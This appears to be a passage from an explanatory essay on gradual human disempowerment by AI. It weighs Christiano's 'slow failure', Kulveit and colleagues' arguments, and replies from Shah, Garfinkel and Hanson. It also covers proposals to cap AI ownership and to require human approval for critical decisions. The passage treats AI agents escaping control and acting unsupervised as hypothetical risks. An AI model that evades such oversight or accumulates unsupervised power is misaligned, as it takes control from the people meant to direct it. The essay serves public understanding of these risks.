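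People could also use AI to defend their interests. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made this point about Christiano's slow failure, which seems to assume that human reasoning stays about as good as it is now while machines improve. If agents are obedient, a citizen could ask one to explain a complicated law or find out who is manipulating her. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. It is unclear whether ordinary people would have agents as capable as those of large companies and governments, and whether they would still have enough power to act on the advice.

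If AI agents obey their owners, power may pass to a small group of people instead of to AI systems. That would still be terrible for everyone else, but the problem would be inequality among people more than AI agents escaping control. Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners might lose out, because competition would push them to delegate decisions they no longer understood. This is the problem of the child monarch again, and nobody knows how strong that pressure on the owners would be.

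History also gives some reason for optimism. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has noted that since the industrial revolution, societies have used more and more proxies and pursued them harder, while life has mostly improved. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people were still needed despite past technological advances. Their argument is therefore about a situation that has never occurred, and they don't estimate how likely it is or how long it would take.

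Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a loss. Suppose people hold all of a $100 trillion economy today and later hold 10% of a $10,000 trillion economy. They would be ten times richer, but AI systems would control the other 90%. Hanson has written elsewhere that people could live comfortably in a world run by machines, as long as the machines respected their property rights. Christiano cares about people's share because it determines how much say they have in the long-term future, and he doubts that property rights would be secure. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of most human influence a catastrophe even if living standards don't fall.

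Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of the economy belongs to AI systems, how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much it spends unsupervised. They also suggest requiring human approval for critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own. These rules would keep AI's share of wealth and decisions smaller even if every system behaved well. But following them means giving up some of the benefits of AI, so firms have a reason to get around them and countries have a reason not to adopt them. They therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries adopt them together.
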